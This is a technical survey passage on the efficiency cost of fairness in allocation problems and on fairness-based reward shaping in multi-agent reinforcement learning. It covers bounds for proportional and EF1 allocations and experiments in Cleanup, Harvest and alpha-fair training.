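$$1 - \frac{m-1}{n} - \frac{1}{m}$$

The two-agent case has its own bound of (2 − √3)/4, or about 6.7 per cent. The correction is largest for two agents and quickly becomes negligible as the number of agents grows.

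### Unequal maximum rewards

The good and poor cleaners of the previous section lost 20 per cent under proportional fairness, three times the bound for two agents. Their loss could exceed the bound because their maximum rewards differ (10 for B and 6 for A). Researchers often rescale rewards so that everyone's maximum is 1, but this makes no sense when the units mean something, such as minutes of delay or years of life.

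*Tight Bounds* gives exact limits for any set of maximum rewards. For two agents with maximum rewards L₁ and L₂, where L₁ is at least about 1.62 times L₂, the formula for proportional fairness simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{L_2}{L_1}\right)$$

With 10 and 6 the limit is 20 per cent, so the two cleaners are a worst case for agents with their abilities. The limit rises to 50 per cent as L₂ shrinks towards zero. For n agents it rises to 1 − 1/n, which is 90 per cent for ten agents and 99 per cent for a hundred. This happens because proportional fairness does not depend on the scale of an agent's reward. If one agent can earn a lot and the others almost nothing, each still gets an equal turn, and the group earns about 1/n of the total it could have earned.

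The maximin bound for unequal agents applies to a modified rule, which compares what each agent gets as a fraction of that agent's own maximum. For the two cleaners, this rule selects (3, 5), half of each agent's maximum, while plain maximin selects (3.75, 3.75). The bound does not hold for plain maximin. If A could earn at most 0.1, equal earnings would leave each agent with just under 0.1, and the group would lose 98 per cent of the total.

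### Goods that nobody can split

The planner can't always mix outcomes, because a group may have to divide whole items, such as machines or tasks, once and for all. Studies of these indivisible goods usually assume that an agent values a bundle at the sum of its values for the items in it, and that every agent values the whole collection at 1. They also express the price of fairness as a ratio, which is the highest total value of any allocation divided by the highest total value of a fair one. A ratio of 2 means that the best fair allocation achieves half the total value that is possible without the fairness requirement.

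Two classical standards of fairness are proportionality, under which each agent gets at least 1/n of the value it places on the whole collection, and envy-freeness. Neither is always possible, because if two agents must divide a single good, one of them gets nothing. Researchers therefore use a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), which allows an agent to envy another only if removing a single good from the other's bundle would end the envy. *Fair Allocation of Goods and Chores* (Mishra, Padala and Gujar, 2023) gives the example of two friends sharing seven slices of pizza that they can't cut. A split of four and three is EF1, because removing one slice from the larger share would leave them equal.

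The weaker standard, EF1, has a much smaller worst-case loss than proportionality. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Bei, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a result by Caragiannis and colleagues that the price of proportionality is n − 1 + 1/n. This ratio is 1.5 for two agents, a loss of 33 per cent, and 9.1 for ten, a loss of 89 per cent. The price of EF1 grows only in proportion to √n in large groups.

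An example with two agents and three goods shows the difference. Each agent has 100 points of value to spread over the goods.

| | Good a | Good b | Good c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 49 | 51 |

The highest total is 149, reached by giving good a to agent 1 and goods b and c to agent 2. This leaves agent 1 one point short of its proportional share of 50. Agent 2 needs good c to reach 50, so proportionality therefore requires giving good b to agent 1, although it is worth only 1 point to agent 1 and 49 to agent 2. The total falls to 101, a loss of 32 per cent. Under EF1 the planner can keep the 149-point allocation, because agent 1 no longer envies agent 2 once good c is set aside. Of the eight possible allocations, four are EF1 and only one is proportional, and a planner with more allocations to choose from is less likely to have to accept a wasteful one.

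EF1 can still greatly reduce total value in a large group. Bei and colleagues constructed an example, shown here with nine agents and nine goods. Three specialists each value a separate set of three goods at 1/3 apiece, and the other six agents value every good at 1/9. The highest total is 3, reached when each specialist gets its three favourites. But if one of the six got nothing, another agent would have at least two goods, and removing one would not end the envy, so EF1 would be violated. Each of the six therefore gets a good, which leaves one for each specialist. The total is 1.67, the same as under proportional fairness on the three-link network and for much the same reason.

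Bei and colleagues could show only that the price of EF1 was somewhere between order √n and order n. Barman, Bhaskar and Shah (2020), in *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, proved that √n is correct, by combining two methods of allocation:

- The first method gives each agent one good, chosen so that the total value is as high as possible, and then hands out the rest without breaking EF1. The result is always worth at least 1/2 in total, which is enough if the highest total is no more than about √n.
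- When the highest total is larger, the second method starts from an allocation with a high total. It lets each agent keep its favourite good from its bundle, then adds neighbouring goods step by step while preserving EF1. This secures at least (highest total − 2√n)/(12√n).

The result depends on all agents valuing the whole collection equally. Barman and colleagues show that without this assumption, the price of EF1 rises to order n. Suppose there are n agents and n goods, and one agent values each good at 1 while the others value them at almost nothing. Giving that agent everything yields a total value of n, but EF1 requires giving each agent one good, which reduces the total to about 1.

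### The worst fair allocation

These prices assume that the planner picks the fair allocation with the highest total. If agents are promised only fairness, they may get a fair allocation with a much lower total. Bei and colleagues measure this worst case with the strong price of fairness, which is the highest total of any allocation divided by the lowest total of any fair allocation.

The worst-case loss under EF1 is infinite. Suppose agent 1 wants only good a and agent 2 wants only good b, but each gets the good the other wants. Each envies the other, but the envy disappears if the other agent's only good is removed, so the allocation is EF1 even though its total value is zero.

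| Rule | Price | Strong price |
|---|---|---|
| EF1 | order √n | infinite |
| Round-robin: agents take turns picking their favourite remaining good | n | n² |
| Highest product of rewards | order n | order n |
| Maximin, with ties settled by the next worst-off agent, and so on | order n | order n |
| Pareto efficiency | 1 | order n² |

Choosing the allocation with the highest product of utilities always satisfies EF1 and rules out the most extreme losses that EF1 alone permits. But in the worst case, even the best such allocation loses a factor of order n, compared with order √n for the best EF1 allocation. A designer who controls the allocation can therefore search for a good EF1 allocation, while maximizing the product is safer for one who has to accept whatever a fair procedure produces.

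The worst-case loss is smaller for small groups by most of these measures. For two agents, Bei and colleagues put the price of EF1 between 1.14 and 1.16, which means a loss of about 13 per cent.

### Fair incentives for agents that act over time

The results so far concern a single division of resources, but *Envy-free Policy Teaching to Multiple Agents* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) studies fairness among agents that make a sequence of decisions. Each agent acts in its own copy of the same environment, with its own rewards. A teacher wants all of them to follow one target policy and can add bonuses or penalties to particular actions. If one agent needs a bonus and another would follow the policy anyway, the second may envy the first.

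An incentive scheme is envy-free if no agent could earn more under another agent's bonuses and penalties, even by changing its policy. A weaker version assumes that the agent would keep following the target policy under the other agent's incentives. The price here is the smallest change to the rewards needed for an envy-free scheme, divided by the smallest change needed for any scheme. It therefore measures the teacher's extra effort, not a loss of collective reward.

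The bounds depend on three quantities: the number of agents n, the number m of combinations of a state and an action, and the effective horizon H. The horizon reflects how far ahead the agents look. An agent that values each step's reward at 90 per cent of the previous step's has a horizon of 10 steps, and at 99 per cent it has 100. In the worst case the price grows in proportion to the following expressions:

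| | Weak envy-freeness | Full envy-freeness |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses and penalties allowed | H√m | H·n·√m |
| Bonuses only, same horizon for all agents | H·n·√m | H²·n·√m |

The worst-case price doubles when the number of states quadruples. Under full envy-freeness, it also doubles when the number of agents doubles. Doubling the horizon doubles the price too, except under full envy-freeness with only bonuses, where the price quadruples. Penalties help because a teacher can set the same large penalty for any agent that leaves the target policy. Agents that follow the policy never incur the penalty, so it gives them no reason to envy each other. If the teacher can use only bonuses and the agents have different horizons, an envy-free scheme may not exist.

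Gan and colleagues explain the growth with an example in which one agent needs a single bonus. The other agents envy that agent, but giving them the same bonus would tempt them away from the target policy in many other states. The teacher would then have to correct the rewards in each of those states. Gan and colleagues conclude that fairness adds no significant burden, since the price grows only moderately with the size of the problem. That conclusion is generous for large groups, because a price proportional to n has no upper limit.

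### Losses in simulated energy markets

Typical losses can be far below the worst case. Li, Motoki and Zhang (2024), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations*, simulated a company that buys electricity and divides it among its users. A user's reward is its surplus, the value of the energy minus the payment, and the unit price rises with the total amount that the company buys. In an example with two users, one of whom values energy much more, the results were:

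| Objective | Surplus of user 1 | Surplus of user 2 | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.281 | 3.375 | 3.656 | 0% |
| Alpha = 0.5 | 0.527 | 3.003 | 3.530 | 3.4% |
| Proportional fairness | 0.668 | 2.564 | 3.232 | 11.6% |
| Alpha = 2 | 0.822 | 1.867 | 2.689 | 26.4% |
| Maximin | 0.977 | 0.977 | 1.954 | 46.6% |

Proportional fairness more than doubled user 1's surplus and reduced total surplus by 11.6 per cent. The tight bound on that reduction is over a third for two users whose maximum surpluses are this far apart. Maximin reduced total surplus far more. It raised user 1's surplus by a further 0.309 and lowered user 2's by 1.587, so about 80 per cent of the surplus user 2 lost did not go to user 1.

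Li and colleagues also ran 100 simulations for each of several group sizes. The average loss rose with the number of users but levelled off well short of 100 per cent, whereas the worst-case bounds approach 100 per cent as n grows. The simulated users had fairly similar preferences, drawn at random from a narrow range. The worst case needs a particular mixture of agents that need few resources and agents that need many, and random draws of this kind rarely produce it. In a network where many users have long routes, the loss could come much closer to the bound.

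Studies of other applications have found similar results. *Tight Bounds* cites Dickerson and colleagues (2014), who found a small price of fairness in the standard model of kidney exchange, and a later study of heart transplants in which proportional fairness reduced efficiency less than maximin fairness did.

### Unknown rewards and disobedient agents

Both the bounds and the energy simulations assume that the planner knows what every agent can earn. Li and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic. Errors can increase the loss, and an agent may have a reason to cause them. Suppose the planner equalises the cleaners' earnings but believes that A can earn at most 3, when A can actually earn 6. The planner will then have A clean only 23 per cent of the time. A earns 4.6 instead of 3.75, B earns 2.3, and the loss rises from 25 to 31 per cent. Proportional fairness is unaffected by this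 particular error because it gives the agents equal turns either way.

The planner must also be able to enforce its choice. On the three-link network, a short-route agent gets 1/3 under proportional fairness but could send at a higher rate by ignoring its limit. If the agents learn independently, they may never reach the fair outcome or may soon abandon it, and the bounds don't cover those cases.

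The bounds also measure losses from the highest possible total, not from the total that selfish agents would reach. A hundred agents could therefore lose 81 per cent under proportional fairness and still do better than if they had acted selfishly.

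## Can fairness motives make selfish agents earn more in total?

Selfish learners often earn far less in total than they could, so a fairness motive can make them earn more if it stops them from ruining a shared resource. Designers usually add this motive through reward shaping, which trains each agent on its own reward plus a term that depends on how the others fare. Each agent still learns independently. Researchers judge the group only by the rewards from the game itself, such as apples and fines.

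The extra term can express altruism or fairness. An altruistic agent gains whenever others earn more. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark suite whose methods include reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a share of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others. If two agents each keep two thirds, each values the other's apple half as much as its own, which is an altruism weight of 0.5. A fairness motive depends instead on the gaps between agents' rewards. The two motives can affect the total differently, and several experiments combine them.

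### How a penalty changes a free-rider's choice

The best-known fairness motive is inequity aversion, a dislike of earning either less or more than others. In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, described it with the formula

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{v}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \frac{g}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

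Here xᵢ is what player i earns. The weight v sets the penalty for earning less than others (envy), and g sets the penalty for earning more (guilt). A player with g = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player, because the gift narrows the gap by two dollars. A player with v = 4 who is behind would pay a dollar to make the other player lose $1.25.

The two herders from earlier show how guilt can raise the total. If both graze lightly, each earns 50. If only one grazes heavily, that herder earns 60 and the other earns 20. With g = 0.3, guilt over the lead of 40 subtracts 12 from the free-rider's payoff, leaving 48, which is less than the 50 from grazing lightly. Any g above 0.25 makes light grazing the better choice when the other herder grazes lightly, and the total can rise from 60 to 100.

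Guilt removes the temptation to exploit a neighbour who grazes lightly, but not the fear of being exploited. A herder whose neighbour grazes heavily still earns more by doing the same (30 against 20), and envy makes earning 20 even less attractive. One selfish herder can therefore bring both down to 30. Fehr and Schmidt found the same problem in larger groups, where under some conditions a single selfish player can lead everyone else to contribute nothing, however much they care about equity.

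### Inequity aversion in Cleanup and Harvest

In games with many steps, agents eat at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would be misleading. Hughes and colleagues solved this by giving each agent a smoothed reward, a running total in which older rewards gradually fade:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

r is the reward at step t, γ is the agent's discount factor, and λ controls how fast old rewards fade. At every step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus the envy and guilt penalties, which now depend on gaps between smoothed rewards.

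Small weights can have large effects because the penalty for a single reward repeats over many steps. If γλ is 0.9, an apple adds 1 to the smoothed reward at first, then 0.9, then 0.81, and 10 in total. With a guilt weight of 0.05, an agent that stays ahead of everyone loses 0.5 in penalties for that apple, ignoring discounting. If γλ is 0.96, it loses 1.25, which is more than the 1 it gains from the apple, so it does better by not eating.

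Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents and compared them with selfish learners that used the same algorithm. Their strongest results came from an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. Guilt substantially raised the collective reward in Cleanup. Two of the five agents regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group didn't need fines. Envy did not help, because fining a free-rider does not by itself make cleaning more attractive.

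The pattern reversed in Harvest, where guilt helped only a little and envy helped much more. Even one envious agent among five could keep the trees alive by fining agents that picked too much, but the group lost a large part of its harvest to these fines.

Timing explains part of the benefit. An agent that picks too many apples gets them at once, but the damage appears much later, so a learner struggles to connect the two. The fairness penalty arrives immediately, and when Hughes and colleagues delayed it, the benefit disappeared.

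The same motives can also reduce total earnings. In a small test game, one agent had twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button that destroyed the richer agent's uneaten apples. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, retrained the inequity-averse agents with a newer algorithm and reported the group's total reward per episode, averaged over eight runs. In Cleanup with five agents, selfish agents earned 248 and inequity-averse ones 964, and the poorest agent's reward rose from 5 to 96. But in Harvest with seven agents, selfish agents earned 211 and inequity-averse ones −1,935. Each hit removes 51 from the total, so a total that low requires at least 38 hits. The results varied widely between runs, but they show that envy does not reliably help in Harvest.

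Mohamed and colleagues also found a flaw in the original penalty. It counts an agent that has just cleaned the river as poor, even though apples will soon grow for it, so agents with strong guilt stop eating. Their version adds an estimate of what each agent is about to earn. It raised the Cleanup total to 1,353 and the poorest agent's reward to 252, close to the average of 271. Each of the five agents ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

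### Social value orientation

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, took a different measure from social psychology. Social value orientation is the division of rewards that an agent prefers between itself and others, and they express it as an angle:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{\text{own reward}}\right)$$

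The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if the others get everything. An agent that earns 3 while the others average 5 has an angle of 59°. Each agent has a target angle and receives a penalty proportional to its distance from the target. The angle does not depend on the total earned, so two agents that earn 0.1 each meet a 45° target just as well as two that earn 100 each.

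McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played Cleanup and a variant of Harvest in groups of five. Every agent had the same target in some populations, while targets varied around an average in others. The equality scores below run from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1.

| Target angle | Harvest variant: total | Equality | Cleanup: total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
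| 0° for all (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| 45° for all (equal split) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 90° for all (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The equal-split target, the purest fairness motive in the table, barely raised the total. In the Harvest variant the gain was 13 per cent, less than the typical variation between selfish populations, and in Cleanup the group still earned almost nothing. Altruism raised the total far more but left most of the reward with a few agents. Because every agent preferred the others to earn, most worked and a few specialised in eating.

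Mixed populations avoided this deadlock. In Cleanup, the 75° mixture had both the highest total and the highest equality. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the equal-split agents, because McKee and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by testing only altruistic populations.

### The Fair-Efficient Network

An equal split of nothing can satisfy a 45° target, but Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a reward that also depends on how much the group earns. Their Fair-Efficient Network trains each agent on

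$$\hat r_i = \frac{\bar u / c}{\varepsilon + |u_i/\bar u - 1|}$$

where uᵢ is the agent's average reward so far, ū is the average of these across the group, and c is the most an agent can earn in one step. The small constant ε, set to 0.1, prevents division by zero. The top of the fraction grows with the group's earnings, and the bottom grows as the agent moves away from the average in either direction. An agent 20 per cent above or below the average gets a third of what it would get at the average, because the bottom rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

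A single network had trouble learning from this reward, so Jiang and Lu gave each agent a controller and four sub-policies. One maximises the agent's own reward, and the others learn different ways of behaving. Every 25 or 50 steps, the controller selects which one to use. It usually selected the selfish sub-policy when the agent was below average and one of the others when it was above.

They tested the network in three games. In the first, four agents shared one resource that only one could use at a time. In the second, ten agents hunted for food and became larger and faster with every catch. In the third, five agents each made a different part of a product. The unevenness score is the standard deviation of the agents' rewards divided by their average, so 0 means all agents earned the same.

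| Game and measure | Selfish | Inequity-averse | Fair-Efficient Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource: time in use | 96% | 72% | 90% |
| Unevenness | 1.57 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Hunting: total catch | 791 | 702 | 830 |
| Unevenness | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Factory: finished products | 19 | 19 | 48 |
| Unevenness | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Fairness reduced the use of the shared resource, which selfish agents already used 96 per cent of the time. Fairness raised output most in the factory, where each product needs one part from every agent, so the least productive agent limits the total and surplus parts are wasted. In the hunting game, the poorest agent's catch rose from 1 to 79, while the total rose by only 5 per cent.

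The fairness reward alone did not produce these gains. Without the controller and sub-policies, the same reward led to 57 per cent use of the resource, a catch of 251 and only 15 products, all below the selfish agents' results. The inequity-averse agents were also at a disadvantage, because Jiang and Lu gave them the weights that Hughes and colleagues had chosen for other games.

### Combining altruism and fairness

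Wei and colleagues combined the two motives in one utility function, which they apply to the rewards an agent expects in future rather than those it has already received. It belongs to a family that economists call constant elasticity of substitution. The standard version for two agents is

$$U = \left(s\,x_{\text{own}}^{\rho} + (1-s)\,x_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The selfishness coefficient s is the weight on the agent's own reward, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. With equal weights, the function ranks outcomes the same way as alpha-fairness with alpha = 1 − ρ.

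For Cleanup, Wei and colleagues chose s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With s = 0.3, an agent with ten apples would prefer to give them all away if ρ were 1, but to keep about 2.6 at ρ = 0.2. They trained pairs of agents in a hard version of the game, ten times with each method. Equality here uses the 2(N−1) formula.

| Agents trained on | Total per step | Equality | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
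| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |
| Group's average reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |

The combined motive more than doubled the selfish agents' total reward and exceeded the group-reward agents' total by 72 per cent. The group-reward agents were trained to maximise the total, but they settled on a poor arrangement in which one agent did all the cleaning. They cleaned almost as much as the fair agents but earned only 0.64 units of reward per unit of cleaning, compared with 1.03. The combined motive helped the agents find a better arrangement, but no motive can raise the highest possible total.

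In two-agent Harvest, agents with the combined motive earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.58 for the group baseline. The selfish agents were slightly more equal (0.99 against 0.96) because both picked the trees bare. These figures come from a single random seed.

Wei and colleagues also varied each motive separately. In Cleanup, more altruism led to more cleaning, but extreme altruism sharply reduced equality. A stronger preference for equality made the agents share the cleaning and the apples more evenly without noticeably changing total cleaning. In Harvest, altruism prevented over-picking, while varying ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference. Much of the gain in total earnings therefore seems to come from altruism, with fairness mainly affecting who does the work.

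### What a comparison with selfish agents can show

Most of these experiments use the selfish baseline, so a motive that prevents waste can raise the total even if it wastes something itself.

In the modified herder game, where a lone heavy grazer earns 90, a guilt weight above about 0.57 makes light grazing the best reply to light grazing. The total can then rise from 60 to 100, a gain of 67 per cent, but this is still 9 per cent below the maximum of 110.

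Escape Room, another game that Mohamed and colleagues used, allows the same comparison with trained agents. A door opens if at least three of five agents pull a lever at the same time. Each agent that pulls loses 1, and each agent standing at the door when it opens gains 10. The highest total is 17, when three pull and two leave. Selfish agents never learn to pull. Inequity-averse agents reached 17, but the same three pulled the lever and lost 1 in every episode.

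To share the burden, Mohamed and colleagues added a record of past earnings and used it to reduce the gains of agents who had been ahead. All five agents then took turns and the poorest averaged 1.27, but the total fell to 13.1. In principle, identical agents could take turns without any loss, but these agents lost 23 per cent because they had no signal showing whose turn it was.

| Game | Selfish total | Total with a fairness motive | Highest total | Shortfall |
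|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified herder game | 60 | 100 | 110 | 9% |
| Escape Room | about 0 | 13.1 | 17 | 23% |
| Cleanup (Mohamed and colleagues) | 248 | 1,353 | 1,710 | 21% |
| Harvest variant (McKee and colleagues) | 588 | 666 | 1,553 | 57% |

In the last two rows, the highest total is only the best that any trained agents achieved, so the true shortfall could be larger. The total of 1,710 in Cleanup came from agents that weighted others' rewards alongside their own, and the poorest of them earned nothing. That total varied widely between runs, so the 21 per cent is a rough estimate.

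### Objections and replies

Most of these motives require agents to know what the others earn, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but harder between cars from competing manufacturers. Jiang and Lu reduced this requirement by letting neighbouring agents exchange estimates of the group's average. The hunting total hardly changed (841 against 830), but the agents still had to report their earnings truthfully.

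The improved Cleanup agents of Mohamed and colleagues did not need reports of each other's rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own rewards, then used those predictions to estimate the others' rewards from what it saw them do. This works best if all agents value the same things. When two of the five agents valued apples twice as much, they still ate about as many as the others and so ended with about twice the reward. Inequity aversion also failed when agents saw only the part of the map around them, because they misjudged how far ahead they were. Demir and colleagues' criticism of equal rewards for unequal agents applies to both inequity aversion and social value orientation.

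A second objection is that the penalties make learning harder. A smoothed reward depends on the past, so the same action in the same place can earn different rewards at different times. Hughes and colleagues dealt with this by letting agents observe everyone's smoothed reward. But the penalties also change as the other agents learn. In Jiang and Lu's hunting game, a single network needed about 6,000 episodes to learn from the fairness reward, compared with 300 for the version with sub-policies.

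Another weakness is that researchers tune the weights for each game. Wei and colleagues used ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup but 0.6 in Harvest, and McKee and colleagues halved their penalty between the two games. Selfish agents have no such weights, so some of the measured advantage may come from the tuning. Mohamed and colleagues guarded against this by choosing weights on three training runs and reporting results from eight new ones. They also tested agents that had no information about others and whose own rewards were simply rescaled. In Harvest these agents earned 302, compared with 211 for ordinary selfish agents and 271 for the improved inequity-averse ones. The apparent benefit of fairness in that game may therefore be a side effect of changing the size of the rewards.

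In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to measure the guilt weight instead of tuning it. They used data from 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes on a partner's behalf, and rated their happiness along the way. They estimated a guilt weight of 1.12 from the extra unhappiness people felt when their own choice hurt the partner. The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 7.39.

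Agents trained with this weight chose the safe option 46 per cent of the time, close to the 48 per cent for humans and well above the 10 per cent for selfish agents. The average gap between the two agents' returns fell from 2.5 to 1.6, but their total return also fell, from 22.7 to 18.4. Part of the fall in the total may be the guilt penalty itself rather than lost winnings. The lottery has no shared resource for selfish agents to ruin, so guilt could not raise the total by preventing waste.

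## What does fairness cost when training targets the whole group's welfare?

A designer who controls every agent can train them all on one shared objective instead of adding a fairness motive to each agent's own reward. If that objective is simply the agents' total reward, the trained agents are the group baseline. Several experiments report that agents trained on a fair objective earned a higher total than this baseline. This means the baseline agents earned less than they could have, since a perfectly trained baseline would reach the highest possible total.

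### Giving more weight to agents that earn little

Many reinforcement learning algorithms adjust a policy by using the advantage of each action, which is how much more reward the action brings than the agent would expect on average in the same situation. To maximise the group's total, a designer adds up the advantages of all the agents. In their June 2026 paper on alpha-fair training, Xu and colleagues use a weighted sum instead:

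$$A_F = \sum_{i} \frac{A_i}{(\nu + V_i)^{\alpha}}$$

Here Aᵢ is agent i's advantage from the group's joint action, Vᵢ is the return agent i expects over the episode, and ν is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. The weights come from the alpha-fairness formula, whose slope is x^(−α). A small gain for agent i therefore raises the objective by the gain divided by Vᵢ^α.

If agent A expects 3 apples and agent B expects 5, and we ignore ν, one more apple for A counts as much as 1.29 apples for B at alpha = 0.5, 1.67 at alpha = 1 and 2.15 at alpha = 1.5. Training at alpha = 1 would encourage an action that gives A one more apple and leaves B with one and a half fewer. Training at alpha = 0.5, or on the plain total, would discourage it.

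The agents update their policies one at a time in a random order. Each update accounts for the changes that earlier agents have just made, and a limit on its size keeps the calculation reliable. Xu and colleagues prove that the fair objective never falls under this procedure, and that training settles where no agent can raise the objective by changing its policy alone. The result can still be poor. If a river needed two cleaners before any apples grew, a group in which nobody cleaned would stay that way, because one agent cleaning alone would achieve nothing. The proof also assumes that agents can see the whole environment.

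### How much altruism cooperation needs

Agents with a shared objective value each other's rewards as much as their own, which is an altruism weight of 1. In their February 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues worked out how far the weight, w, can fall before cooperation breaks down in a two-player dilemma, which gave the threshold for the herders earlier. Because each player counts rewards in logarithms, defecting against a cooperator doesn't pay if

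$$\log R + w \log R \ \ge\ \log T + w \log S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w \ \ge\ \frac{\log (T/R)}{\log (R/S)}$$

With T = 5, R = 4 and S = 1, the weight w must be at least log(5/4)/log 4, or about 0.16. If the players add up plain rewards instead of logarithms, w must be at least (T − R)/(R − S), or 1/3.

The logarithm lowers the threshold because it measures proportional changes. Defecting raises the defector's reward from 4 to 5 and cuts the other player's from 4 to 1. The harm is three times the gain in raw reward but about six times the gain in log reward, because the other player ends up with so little.

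The same property makes it harder to escape from mutual defection. Suppose two defectors get 2 each. A player who starts cooperating alone halves its own reward to 1 and raises the other's to 5. A weight of 1/3 is enough to justify this with plain rewards, but with logarithms it has to be about 0.76. Players who use logarithms are therefore less willing to exploit a cooperator, but also less willing to cooperate first when both are defecting.

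The logarithmic threshold also depends on where the designer sets zero reward. Adding 10 to every payoff raises it from 0.16 to 0.29, because the same changes in payoff are now proportionally smaller, while the plain threshold stays at 1/3. Subtracting 0.9 instead lowers the logarithmic threshold to 0.08. Xu and colleagues' formal definition subtracts the lowest payoff in the game, but they derive the threshold without this step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the lowest payoff is S, so subtracting it would leave the victim with zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any positive weight would then sustain cooperation.

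### Three times as many apples in Cleanup

Xu and colleagues tested proportional fairness in Cleanup with seven agents and 100-step episodes. Each agent had its own neural network and saw only the area around it. By the end of training, agents trained on the fair objective, with an altruism weight of 1, ate about 120 apples per episode, and all seven ate similar amounts. Agents trained on the group's total reward with the same kind of algorithm ate about 40. Only two of them learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing, and the equality index was about 0.2.

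The agents trained on the total collected 40 apples, while the fair agents collected 120 in the same game, so the agents trained on the total missed at least two thirds of what they could have earned. Xu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the reward signal. Each agent received credit for everyone's apples, whatever it had done itself, so it struggled to learn which of its own actions helped. If the earnings of seven agents vary independently and by similar amounts, the random variation in their total is about 2.6 times the variation in one agent's earnings.

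The fair objective also counts everyone's rewards, so it doesn't remove the noise from other agents' rewards. But an agent that has barely learned to eat has a low expected return, so the fair objective gives a lot of weight to its first few apples. This probably helped the idle agents start learning.

The agents also did better when they were partly selfish. Xu and colleagues tried several altruism weights with their main algorithm, and 0.7 gave the most apples. A weight of 1 gave the fewest apples and the least equal division, though the equality index stayed between 0.8 and 0.95 at every weight. The harvest also dropped at 0.2, because the agents put too little effort into coordinating the cleaning. A second, less stable algorithm did best at 0.5.

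### A stronger baseline

Xu and colleagues suggested repeating the comparison with newer algorithms for training on the total. Their June paper does this with HATRPO and HAPPO, which differ mainly in how they limit the size of each update. Xu and colleagues trained each algorithm on the total and on alpha-fair objectives with alpha = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, in episodes of 500 steps.

In Harvest, the fair agents ate slightly more apples than the baseline agents and divided them more evenly. A higher alpha generally gave a more equal division, except with HAPPO at an alpha of 1.5, which was hard to tune. In Cleanup, a higher alpha also brought more equality, but the gain in apples was minimal, compared with a threefold advantage in the earlier experiment. Longer episodes and other changes may account for part of the difference, but the result fits the view that the earlier baseline was badly trained.

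Even the slight gain in Harvest is uncertain. Xu and colleagues report these results as learning curves whose shaded bands show variation across neighbouring points in training, not between separate runs. They also tuned the algorithms separately. In Harvest, for example, HAPPO's learning rate was 0.0003 when it trained on the total but 0.0005 at alpha = 1 and 1.5.

The theoretical guarantee did not bring a clear practical benefit. The February method, which has no such guarantee, outperformed the new fair algorithms in Cleanup. In Harvest, it matched the fair version of HATRPO on both apples collected and equality. Its agents also collected more apples there than those trained with the fair version of HAPPO, but the apples were divided less evenly among them.

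Training became unstable when alpha was above 1. Suppose ν is 0.1, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments, and one agent has an expected return of 10 while another, which hasn't learned to eat apples, has an expected return of 0. An apple for the second agent then counts about 10 times as much as one for the first at alpha = 0.5, 100 times as much at alpha = 1 and 1,000 times as much at alpha = 1.5. At 1.5, the updates depend almost entirely on the least successful learner, whose results are often erratic. With HAPPO at 1.5, the number of apples in Cleanup repeatedly dropped sharply. With HATRPO at 1.5, Xu and colleagues cut the permitted size of each update in that game to a tenth of its usual value. Raising alpha may therefore not be enough for a designer who wants something close to maximin.

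### Removing conflicts between an agent and its group

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) keeps each agent's own reward and the group's average reward as separate objectives. For each objective, the agent calculates a gradient, the direction of policy change that raises the objective fastest. The two gradients conflict if they point more than 90 degrees apart.

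If the agent's own gradient and the group's gradient don't conflict, the agent follows a weighted average of the two. If they conflict, an agent whose expected return is below the group's average follows its own gradient, after removing the part that would lower the group's average. An agent whose expected return is above the average follows the group's gradient, after removing the part that would lower its own return.

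For example, suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers. The agent's own gradient is (1, 2) and the group's is (1, −1). They conflict, because 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1 is negative. If the agent is behind, the method subtracts the conflicting part:

$$(1, 2) - \frac{-1}{2}\,(1, -1) = (1.5,\ 1.5)$$

This step is perpendicular to the group's gradient. If the step is small, it raises the agent's own return and leaves the group's average almost unchanged.

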